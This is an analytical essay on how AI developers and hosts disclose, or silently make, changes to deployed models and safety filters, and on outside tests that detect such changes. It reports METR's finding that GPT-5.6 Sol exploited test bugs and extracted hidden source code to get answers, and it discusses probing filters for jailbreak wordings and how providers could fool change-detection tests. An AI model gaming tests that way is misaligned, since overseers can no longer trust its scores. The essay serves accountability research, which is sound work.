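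Hiding the filter also let Anthropic make it narrower. Attackers can probe a visible filter for rewordings that get past it, so it has to be broader and catches more innocent requests. Anthropic warned of this when it reversed the policy, and it soon affected some users. The filter downgraded one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The commenter said that the work was still good and that they knew about the switch only because of the notice.

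Developers also need to be able to fix safeguards quickly. Anthropic lists rapid responses to jailbreaks among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the UK institute took a few hours to get a single harmful cybersecurity answer out of the new model, and two days to extend the method to longer tasks. If someone posts a working jailbreak on a Saturday night, the developer should block it that night. A rule that required public notice or a new round of testing first would leave the model exposed in the meantime, and people who hadn't seen the jailbreak could learn it from a detailed notice.

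These arguments are serious, but most of them are about telling users when the filter acts on a request. Attackers can use that information to learn which wording gets through. They would learn far less from a changelog entry that gives the date a filter changed. The risk of probing therefore justifies much less secrecy about those dates than about individual decisions.

Even for individual decisions, Anthropic's own practice weakens the argument. It chose visible filters for cybersecurity and biological weapons, where a successful attack could do more immediate harm, and accepted false alarms as a result. Outside attackers found no universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find weaknesses. If visible filters can be strong enough in those areas, they can probably be strong enough for AI development.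 Anthropic more or less conceded this when it said it had made the filter invisible partly to ship quickly.

It's also unclear how long a hidden filter would fool a serious opponent. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a state would study the pattern of poor answers and learn to treat them as refusals. Someone replied that this would be hard for anyone who had never seen the model at full strength. I find the reply fairly convincing for the first few weeks, but less so once other models of similar ability can be compared with it.

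### Three ways to log a confidential change

As a compromise, a developer could publish log entries without technical detail. Each entry could give the time of the change, the topic, the apps or interfaces affected, whether the filter became stricter or looser, and which published results may be out of date. For Anthropic's reversal, the entry might have read: "11 June, 18:00 UTC. Requests about frontier AI development now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice. Fable 5 previously gave weaker answers. Earlier scores in this area may be too low." (The time is invented.) An evaluator could have used this entry to decide which tests to repeat, and an attacker would have learned almost nothing they couldn't find out with a single request.

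The riskiest item to publish is the direction of the change, because news of a looser filter encourages people to try again. Developers already accept this risk when the news is good for customers. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* links to an announcement that the company has changed Fable 5's biology filter to reduce false alarms substantially. It would be inconsistent to announce that a filter raises fewer false alarms but treat the date when a filter was tightened as too dangerous to publish.

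Brief entries can still be too vague, such as OpenAI's description of GPT-4o as "more proactive". They also can't cover every small adjustment in useful detail. On 10 June, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter switched the conversation to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter in between, though a single question isn't much evidence. If developers adjust filters this often, a daily entry with the rates of false alarms and missed attacks on a fixed set of test prompts might be more useful than a separate note on each adjustment.

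With delayed publication, a developer that discovers a jailbreak on a Saturday night can block it immediately and publish the details once the danger has passed. When it blocks the jailbreak, it also posts a notice such as "Safety filter changed at 23:40; details within 14 days", so testers know that results from before and after 23:40 may differ. Without that notice, testers get no warning until the details appear, as happened with GPT-5.2's reasoning settings. The delay needs a fixed limit, because otherwise a developer could call every embarrassing change urgent.

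Delayed disclosure wouldn't have solved the problem with Anthropic's original filter, because Anthropic intended to hide the filter's individual decisions for as long as it was running. Evaluators would have needed a record of which of their own requests the filter had affected. A developer could give approved testers that record after a test ends, so they could score affected and unaffected requests separately without helping anyone probe the filter in real time. Lambert has suggested going further by giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the restrictions. That would help them study the model, but they would still need to test the filtered version to learn what the public gets.

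The remaining option is to give full entries only to a regulator, much as the EU expects the largest platforms to report on risky features before deploying them. A regulator could check things that the public can't, such as whether the hidden filter really affected 0.03 percent of traffic and whether its scope was growing. But a hospital or university reading an old evaluation wouldn't know that the result no longer applied unless the regulator announced it. Confidential entries would therefore work better alongside a brief public log than in place of one.

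Forethought gives another reason not to rely on regulators alone. Developers can apply a hidden intervention to a particular group or even a single person, and governments could press them to do so, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions, and to prominently disclose those they do use. Employees who discovered a violation could then reasonably blow the whistle. Forethought considers such pledges fairly weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them eventually. But if the government had asked for the change, a log that only the government could read would protect nobody, while the pledges would still apply.

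## GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026: logged updates and an unlogged one

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI published a system card for two new ChatGPT models that also included safety test scores for two earlier updates to the model they replaced, GPT-5.5 Instant. This was close to a changelog with safety tests attached, since readers could compare results on the same tests before and after each update. But the scores appeared weeks after the updates, and in July OpenAI had reduced another model's reasoning without logging the change.

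### Three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), calls the company's Instant model "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". OpenAI updated the model on 28 May and 24 June without changing its name.

The August system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has separate scores for the launch version and the two updates. Each score is the share of the model's responses that stayed within OpenAI's policies, so higher is better.

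| Test | At launch | After the May update | After the June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Self-harm in simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 |

The first two tests use difficult conversations like those that came up in real use. In the self-harm test, a simulated user tries to draw the model into unsafe answers over a long conversation and adapts to its replies. OpenAI scores every message the model writes, because some problems emerge only after many turns.

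At launch, 16.1 percent of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages in the self-harm evaluation broke the policy. The rate was 14.8 percent after the May update and 3.3 percent after the June one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for Plus and Pro subscribers in August, scored 0.901, a failure rate of 9.9 percent. That is three times the June rate, and OpenAI reports the drop in score as statistically significant.

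OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Sol may therefore break the rules in fewer than one in ten of its everyday messages about self-harm. In online experiments with Sol, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of evidence disagreed.

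The online result is only partly reassuring, because an experiment on ordinary traffic may include very few conversations as long and hostile as the simulated ones. OpenAI had also promised to investigate, in almost the same words, when it launched GPT-5.5 Instant in May. The August card doesn't include the findings of that earlier investigation.

The June update had mixed safety results. It greatly reduced failures on self-harm, but failures on sexual content involving minors rose from 0.9 to 6.1 percent. OpenAI doesn't give a significance test for that rise, since it compares only the new August models with the June version. It also doesn't give the number of prompts. The card's six extremism scores match three, four or five failures in a set of 53 prompts, so small changes in those scores may not be meaningful.

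### When the scores came out

Readers of the release notes would not have guessed that the May update had affected safety. The 28 May entry, copied in tech234a's *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring* (2026), describes better "response style and quality", with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. In the same entry, OpenAI announced that it was removing canvas, a feature for writing and coding. *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, from the technology site Thurrott, described the update in the same terms.

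The June announcement was similar. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) summarises it as better goal detection, closer attention to complex instructions, more relevant local shopping results and less formulaic formatting. The summary has no safety scores.

The model's system card provided no more information at the time. On 20 June, more than three weeks after the May update, OpenAI's web version of the card still had only the launch scores and no change log. The May and June scores seem to have first appeared in the August card, 70 days after the first update and 43 days after the second. OpenAI began replacing the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on the day it published that card.

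In 2025 OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their limitations. It announced these two updates but left out the information an evaluator most needed. A likely reason is that OpenAI writes release notes for ordinary users and system cards for new models, and neither suited an update to an existing model. A wish to hide bad news doesn't fully explain the omission, because the May update cut failures on sexual content involving minors from 17.1 to 0.9 percent.

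Suppose a children's charity had tested GPT-5.5 Instant on sexual content in mid-May and advised schools against using it. The charity could have learned from the 28 May release note that its results came from an earlier version, but it would have had no particular reason to repeat the test, since the note was about style. With the May scores, it would have known that its results were probably far too pessimistic and, in June, that some of the improvement might have been lost.

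The August card also doesn't repeat every test for every version. It has no score for the June update on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. On HealthBench, a set of tests of medical answers, it has scores for the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant but not for the May or June updates, so readers can't tell from the card whether either update gave worse medical advice.

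### Why launch scores go out of date

As in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI usually takes older models' scores from their latest versions when it compares a new model with them. This is the useful comparison for someone deciding whether to switch. If a model scored 0.90 at launch and an update raised it to 0.95, a new model that scores 0.93 is slightly worse than what people have now, even though it beats the old launch score. (These numbers are invented.)

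The practice is a problem for anyone who later finds the original card, because its 0.90 no longer describes the model on offer. The new card's 0.95 may differ because the model changed or because OpenAI changed the test. OpenAI acknowledges both possibilities and warns that policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards.

The self-harm test shows how misleading such a comparison can be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported a score of 0.913 at launch, but the August card reported 0.839 for the same launch version. Someone who compared Sol's 0.901 with the first score would conclude that ChatGPT had become slightly worse since May, although Sol scored 6.2 points higher than the launch version in the August card.

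The test itself had probably become harder, since GPT-5.3 Instant, an older model, also scored lower in August (0.816) than in May (0.924). On the hate test, by contrast, the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant rose from 0.827 in the May card to a perfect 1.000 in the August card.

OpenAI reran the launch version, which makes it possible to separate the effect of changing the test from the effect of changing the model. The self-harm score rose by 5.4 points, from 0.913 in the launch card to 0.967 for the June update. The change in the test lowered the score by 7.4 points, and the change in the model raised it by 12.8. This assumes that the column headed "GPT-5.5 Instant" is the launch version, which seems safe because the May and June updates have their own columns. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for GPT-5.3 Instant, because it has only one column in each card.

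OpenAI has sometimes labelled its results more carefully. The GPT-5.3 Instant card says that its results are for "the version shipped on 2/26/2026" and that the comparison scores come from the versions current at that model's launch. Readers can therefore match the scores to a version and date even after the model changes. The GPT-5.5 Instant card, published two months later, has no equivalent line.

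### One name for two versions of Sol

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The August card describes an updated Sol that OpenAI released only for chats in ChatGPT. Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and ChatGPT Work kept the earlier version. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had optimised the new version for everyday chats. The card calls the two versions "GPT-5.6 Sol (July)" and "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)".

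A name and a date were enough to identify a set of weights for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, but for GPT-5.6 Sol the reader also needs to know which product the tester used. On the afternoon of 10 August, a subscriber could have used both versions by moving from a chat to Codex.

In June, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026), an independent evaluator, access to the final version. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

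METR published these findings under the name GPT-5.6 Sol. From the month labels, a programmer using Codex in late August could conclude that the findings still applied to the model they were using, or at least to its weights. Someone using Sol in ChatGPT could conclude that METR had tested an earlier version, and that theirs might cheat at a higher or lower rate. Without the labels, both would probably have assumed that the findings applied to their version.

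OpenAI repeated some of its July tests on the August version. On prompts that could help with severe biological misuse, the share of safe answers rose from 0.943 to 0.954. In cybersecurity, it rose from 0.981 to 0.999 on prompts from real use but fell from 0.998 to 0.982 on synthetic ones. A useful log entry would contain paired results like these, which suggest that the July findings on refusals carried over fairly well.

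OpenAI did not repeat every test. It skipped its tests of whether Sol could speed up AI research, reasoning that the two versions had similar capabilities and that the July one was below its threshold for high risk. It ran the cybersecurity capability tests on near-final versions of the new models and said that it had not afterwards added any training intended to improve hacking skills. Both decisions were reasonable ways to save work, and because OpenAI disclosed them, readers can tell which results depend on the versions being similar.

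The month labels also identify the model better than they identify its safety filters. OpenAI's July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology examples and 80.6 percent of high-risk cybersecurity examples in a difficult test set. Part of that system watches patterns in Sol's internal calculations. OpenAI says it has to train and tune that part separately for each model because the patterns differ.

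The August version has different weights, but the August card gives no new figures for the monitor's performance and refers readers to the July card. OpenAI may well have retuned and retested the monitor, but readers can't tell whether the 94.8 and 80.6 percent figures still hold. OpenAI also fixes weaknesses in its safeguards as people report new jailbreaks, so the filters around "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)" may have changed several times since 6 August.

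The new Sol came with a slider for how much effort the model puts into an answer. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest setting, because most people use it, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Sol's 0.901 on self-harm therefore applies only to the lowest setting. The card has no self-harm score for the highest setting, which subscribers can select, and more reasoning could plausibly make the answers either safer or less safe.

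### What OpenAI's change logs record

OpenAI's July card has a change log at the top and a dated note inside marking material added on 3 August. OpenAI added a description of GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks on other models, and the results of using it against the GPT-5.6 models. This gave readers more evidence about the models, which hadn't changed. A similar note on the GPT-5.5 card marks a 24 April update, in which OpenAI (2026) added more information about the safeguards in its API.

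These notes help people who cite a card. Someone who read the July card at launch and found no GPT-Red results could later tell that OpenAI had added them, which readers of a silently altered journal article can't do. But the July log, like the one in the Astra card, covers only changes to the document. The model's history is in the August card, which has no change log, and readers would have to know to look there.

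Linking the two would take very little work. On 28 May OpenAI could have put a line at the top of the GPT-5.5 Instant card saying that the scores below were for the launch version and ChatGPT now used a newer one. In August it could have added a link to the new scores to that line. Anyone who found the old card through a search engine or a footnote could then have followed it to the newer results.

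OpenAI has at least kept publishing cards for updates since the August one. By late November, its *Deployment safety* page listed an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum for another Luna update on 29 October.

### The reasoning cut in July

In July, OpenAI temporarily lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning budget, a setting that affects how much the model reasons before it answers. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI confirmed the reduction, but the reported figures, a drop from 960 to 128, came from users, not from him.

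If the users were right, Sol's reasoning budget fell by 87 percent. Many questions need little reasoning, and Sol may never have come close to the old limit on them, so the amount it reasoned and the quality of its answers didn't necessarily fall by as much. The cut would have mattered most on long, difficult problems, which evaluators also use to find out what a model can do.

Nobody measured the effect on safety. Sol might have become worse at recognising a harmful request, less able to help with one it failed to refuse, or both.

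OpenAI made another temporary change that month, to Sol's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Sol launched in Codex with a window of 372,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On 13 July, Sottiaux explained on X that OpenAI had gone back to 272,000 because the larger window was using up more of subscribers' allowances than intended. He expected to restore the larger window within days, but users were still discussing the lower limit on 2 August. One of them asked OpenAI to record such changes in the Codex changelog instead of only on X.

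That user complained about lost detail. When a conversation in Codex outgrows the window, the software replaces older material with a summary, and a smaller window makes this happen sooner. The summary may omit an instruction from the start of a long task. If that instruction was "don't delete anything in this folder", losing it could affect safety as well as convenience.

OpenAI has shown how much settings like these can affect a test. In July it investigated why Sol was doing badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The test software was discarding Sol's earlier reasoning and, when a conversation grew too long, cutting off the oldest part. OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and summarise long conversations, as its products do, and Sol's score tripled.

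The tripled score shows that two testers can get very different results from the same weights, and that a tester who doesn't know the settings may blame the model. It isn't an estimate of how much harm the July changes did, because those were different changes.

An entry for the reasoning cut would have taken much less work than the August card, because OpenAI wouldn't have had to run any tests. It could have written: "GPT-5.6 Sol: reasoning budget reduced from 10 July, 14:00 UTC, to 14 July, 09:00 UTC. Weights unchanged. Capability scores from this period may be too low." (The dates and times are invented.) Testers could then have checked their records and repeated only the affected runs. OpenAI had published a late entry of this kind in February, after it cut the reasoning of GPT-5.2 Thinking.

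The August card can't fill the gap because its label "GPT-5.6 Sol (July)" covers the model before, during and after the cut.

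## Can outsiders tell whether a named model has changed?

OpenAI's changelog had no entry for the July cut to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so anyone who relied on it would have assumed nothing had changed. Readers of any public changelog can't see what the company has left out. Outsiders can look for gaps by comparing the company's documents with what its API returns, or by testing the model repeatedly. Repeated tests can detect some changes for less than a dollar a year, but they usually show only that something changed and roughly when.

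### What providers publish

To match a published evaluation to the current model, a reader needs to know exactly which version the developer tested and which version the API now serves. Readers also benefit from knowing which changes would lead the developer to repeat its tests or narrow its earlier claims. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), looked for this information in the public documents of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. None published everything a reader would need.

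The study also includes four small experiments. One examined answers that steer a risky request somewhere safer without refusing it, which a count of refusals would miss. The others compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints (the addresses where providers serve a model), one deployment in different languages, and answers to fixed prompts over 30 days. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. The differences between languages could occur without an update, since the same model can easily be more cautious in English than in another language. The differences over time are more suspicious, but outsiders can't tell whether new weights, a new filter or something harmless caused them without a record of what was running each day.

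*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored a separate sample of nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers put a version or date in their model names, and eight had a changelog, but only two marked safety-relevant changes in it. Seven published safety figures, but only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could request through the API, although it took some of its figures for dangerous capabilities from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering them was the one evaluated.

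Even a well-documented model's evaluation results can be hard to match to a specific version. OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 has results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the results.

One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each score. Abraham and Bucknall also searched for counterexamples whenever every company scored zero. They measured only what companies disclose, so a low score isn't evidence that a company changes its models secretly.

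The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual comparison of AI companies, covers a much wider range of disclosures. The 13 companies in the latest edition scored an average of 41 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell to 30 percent, from 74 percent in 2024 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

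Three of the index's 100 indicators directly concern version records. They cover whether a company has disclosed a protocol for versioning and retiring its model, a change log, and the quantization of the model it serves. (Quantization means storing the weights less precisely to save memory and money, which can alter the answers.) As worded, the change log indicator does not require the log to be complete.

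A high total in the index does not reliably indicate good version records. AI21 Labs came third in the index with 66 points but second to last on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard eight months later. OpenAI came first on the scorecard, although it had fallen into the bottom two of the six companies that the index has scored since 2023.

Testing the models might fill the gaps in the documents, but six of the nine developers on the scorecard have terms of service that could discourage it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have clauses against competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall count because a company could apply them to benchmarking. This scoring is strict, since outsiders regularly publish benchmarks of these companies' models. But Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press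 reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect good-faith testing for research or auditing.

### OpenAI's fingerprints

OpenAI includes a code called system_fingerprint in some API responses and says it identifies the setup that handled the request. It has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 requests, using one US account and the same settings, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

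| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Someone who treated each new fingerprint as a new model would have concluded that gpt-4.1 changed more than 200 times in two months. Even the dated snapshots had dozens of fingerprints each.

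A tester can use fingerprints to work out which snapshot an alias points to, but not to check that the snapshot itself has stayed the same. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94 percent of that snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed there. The May and November snapshots of GPT-4o shared none with any other model name.

These measurements also don't show that OpenAI kept changing how the models behave. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint depends on, and a new one may reflect different hardware or serving software with no effect on safety. If OpenAI spreads requests across many kinds of server, a single set of weights could produce dozens of fingerprints in one afternoon. OpenAI now lists the fingerprint field as deprecated and doesn't include it in its newer API.

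Replicate, one of the hosts on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, has a better identifier. It labels each version with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the version's contents, so any change produces a different code. Old versions remain available, so an evaluator who records the hash can return to the same version later, as long as Replicate runs the version it names.

Asking the model itself is even less reliable. *the name is not the model*, a post on LessWrong, describes a test in which a model reached through one route cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule in about a tenth of its refusals, though the system prompt contained no such rule. The model never mentioned one when reached through another route. The tester couldn't tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden part of the service had supplied it.

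### Comparing answers from two dates

A tester who doesn't want to depend on labels can compare what the model does on two dates. But even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question, because it writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one partly at random.

Some APIs return the chosen token along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, known as *log-probabilities*. If the chance that a reply starts with "Hello" falls from 30 to 22 percent, a tester would need hundreds of replies to notice the change from the text alone, but only a few with log-probabilities. Log-probabilities also fluctuate when the model hasn't changed, because the calculation depends slightly on which chip handles a request and which other requests it is processing. The tester therefore has to check whether a difference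 is larger than the normal fluctuation.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this in four steps:

1. On the first date, send a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", several times. Ask for one token in reply and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens (up to 20 of them).
2. On the second date, do the same with the same prompt and settings.
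3. Average each token's log-probability for each date, and calculate S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|. Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. S is the typical size of the shift.
4. Mix all the replies together, split them at random into two equal groups and calculate S again. Repeat this many times to see how often chance alone produces an S as large as the real one.

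Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester follows two tokens. The average log probability of "Hello" falls from −1.20 on the first date to −1.50 on the second, or from about 30 to 22 percent in probability. The average for "Hi" rises from −2.00 to −1.90. S is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.20 or more, an unchanged model would rarely produce such a difference, so the tester can be fairly confident that something changed.

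To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them slightly further, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. On their test, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The test could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, and even a single step of further training on one conversation. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that takes less compute and alters the weights much less.

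Repeating a set of 100 algebra questions did almost as well overall, at 87.8 percent, and the margins of error overlap. But at GPT-4.1 prices, testing a model every hour for a year would cost $332 with the algebra questions and 14 cents with the letter "x".

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues ran the test hourly on 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host can swap or compress its copy of such a model, even though users might expect open-weight models to be especially stable. The other three changes affected models including xAI's Grok 4 and the version of GPT-4o that Microsoft serves on its Azure cloud.

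Nobody has confirmed most of these changes. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues counted only large changes, where S was at least 1.0 and far outside the endpoint's usual range. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7. The live results therefore provide little information about subtle changes, although the test had detected these in the laboratory.

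A large shift can also have a trivial cause. At one endpoint, the probabilities had stayed the same but now belonged to different tokens, probably because the host had made a superficial change to how it converts numbers into text.

The test found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which it covered from June to December 2025. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprints for that snapshot the following spring. Most of those fingerprints probably had little to do with the model's behaviour, although OpenAI might have started changing the snapshot after December.

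Many changes to a model's safety would not alter its answer to "x", so a tester who cares about refusals should also measure refusals. In the earlier invented example, the number of requests about poisons that Heron 2 refused fell from 970 in 1,000 to 820. A tester could detect a drop that large with only 100 requests on each date. But a fall from 970 to 960 could easily be due to chance, even with 1,000 requests. It is probably most practical to run the cheap "x" test every hour and repeat the expensive safety tests when it detects a change.

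### Detecting a change from the text alone

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log-probabilities. For the rest, testers need a method that uses only the output text.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using prompts for which the model's top two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. API users can often set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but for these prompts, rounding and tiny fluctuations on the server decide between the top two, so the answer varies from one request to the next. A very small change to the weights can break the near-tie, after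 which the model gives the same answer every time.

The B3IT method looks for these prompts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and each later check collects three new answers per prompt. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to a prompt a quarter of the time by chance, but will do so for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. In a test on live services, a shift also had to last at least four days to be counted.

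One study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected changes at eight. A public changelog explained one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open models, recorded that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to a newer model twice the size. The test result alone showed that the endpoint had changed, but not that it was serving a different model. It also independently confirmed the change recorded in the changelog.

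Checking one of those endpoints every hour would cost an average of 52 cents a year. In a broader search, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78 percent of 131 endpoints. The method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token the model writes. This happened with two of OpenAI's open models on Amazon's cloud, and it is a serious limitation now that most leading models reason before they answer.

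### Checking a host against the original weights

Other tests check whether a host is secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it charges for. The tester runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and compares its answers with the host's.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that collects one answer per prompt from the host and many from a trusted copy of the model. The test ranks all the answers to each prompt by how predictable their words are to the trusted model. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts, host answers clustering at one end suggest a different model. The prompts resemble ordinary questions, so a dishonest host can't easily recognise the test and answer it with the real model.

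However, an honest host can fail such a test because hosts choose their own temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate these choices from fraud. It first corrects for anything that makes all the answers more or less surprising to the trusted model. It then counts the individual answers that still look very strange, because a host that diverts a tenth of its traffic to another model will produce a few of these among many normal ones.

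With 200 requests per test, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a substitute model answered 10 percent of requests, the method detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' test never reached a 69 percent detection rate for the main substitutes when it had to allow for the same range of choices an honest provider might make.

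The method did worst in the setting most relevant to model updates, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served by its developer under ordinary conditions. It never detected the substitute at 10 percent of traffic and detected it only 7 percent of the time at 25 percent. It did much better when another company served the same older release, so the outcome depended on the host's settings as well as the model. A successor that closely resembles its predecessor may be very hard to detect if only some users get it.

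Outsiders also can't use these tests on Claude or GPT-6, because they don't have a trusted copy of either model's weights. They can only compare each service's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

### Attestation

A provider could remove much of the uncertainty with *attestation*, hardware-backed cryptographic evidence of which software and weights produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a version that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner can't secretly alter what runs there.

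When the model starts up, the system hashes the weights and any other parts of the configuration that the provider has chosen to include. The hardware then issues a signed report linking these hashes to a key, which the system uses to sign each answer. A tester checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in a published evaluation. If they match, the tester knows, without seeing the weights, that the answer came from the configuration the developer tested.

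A hash mismatch is less informative than a match, because correcting a comma in the system prompt changes the hash just as completely as retraining the model. Separate hashes for the weights, prompt and filters would show which part had changed, but readers would still need a changelog to learn why it was changed and new tests to learn the effects.

Attestation also covers only what the provider measures, and routers and safety filters often run separately from the model. If Anthropic had attested Claude Fable 5's weights but not its filters, it could have removed every filter without changing the hash. Attesting the filters too would have revealed their removal, but it wouldn't have told users when the hidden filter was weakening an answer, because the configuration was the same whether or not the filter acted.

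Users still have to trust the hardware maker, and trust the provider to set the system up correctly. After that, the provider can't tamper with the setup undetected unless it controls the whole attestation system, in which case the evidence is worth little. An independent auditor would probably have to inspect the setup.

The main obstacle to attestation is the difficulty of building it. Ristea and Mavroudis write that commercial AI services would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI. A purely mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer wouldn't require trusting the hardware, but it's far too slow for a busy service. Chauvin and colleagues cite one such system, zkLLM, which takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

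### Honest mistakes and deliberate concealment

Outside tests are well suited to helping an honest provider that doesn't know its own model has changed, as happened when xAI accidentally restored Grok's old instructions. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Providers could run log-probability tests on their own services, where they have full access, and investigate whenever the result shifts without a planned update.

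A provider that wants to hide a change could easily recognise a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour, and keep answering that customer with the old model or saved replies. It could also refuse very short requests. In September 2025 OpenAI started requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the cheapest form of the test there, though not on OpenAI's own API. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to block the test.

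Testers can make evasion harder by sending ordinary-looking prompts from many accounts and locations. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping two sets of prompts, a public one that anyone can use to repeat the test and a private one that testers replace regularly. If a provider has adjusted its new model to look unchanged on the public prompts, the private ones may still reveal a difference. But a provider that learns both sets can adjust the new model to look unchanged on both, so these tests can't prove that a model has stayed the same.

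Attestation could detect a concealed change to any measured component, however well the provider disguised the model's answers. But the provider has to install it first, and a company that wants to conceal changes has little reason to install attestation unless customers or regulators insist. Until then, outsiders have to rely on repeated testing, which gives weaker evidence but doesn't need the company's permission.

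### Which missing entries outsiders could catch

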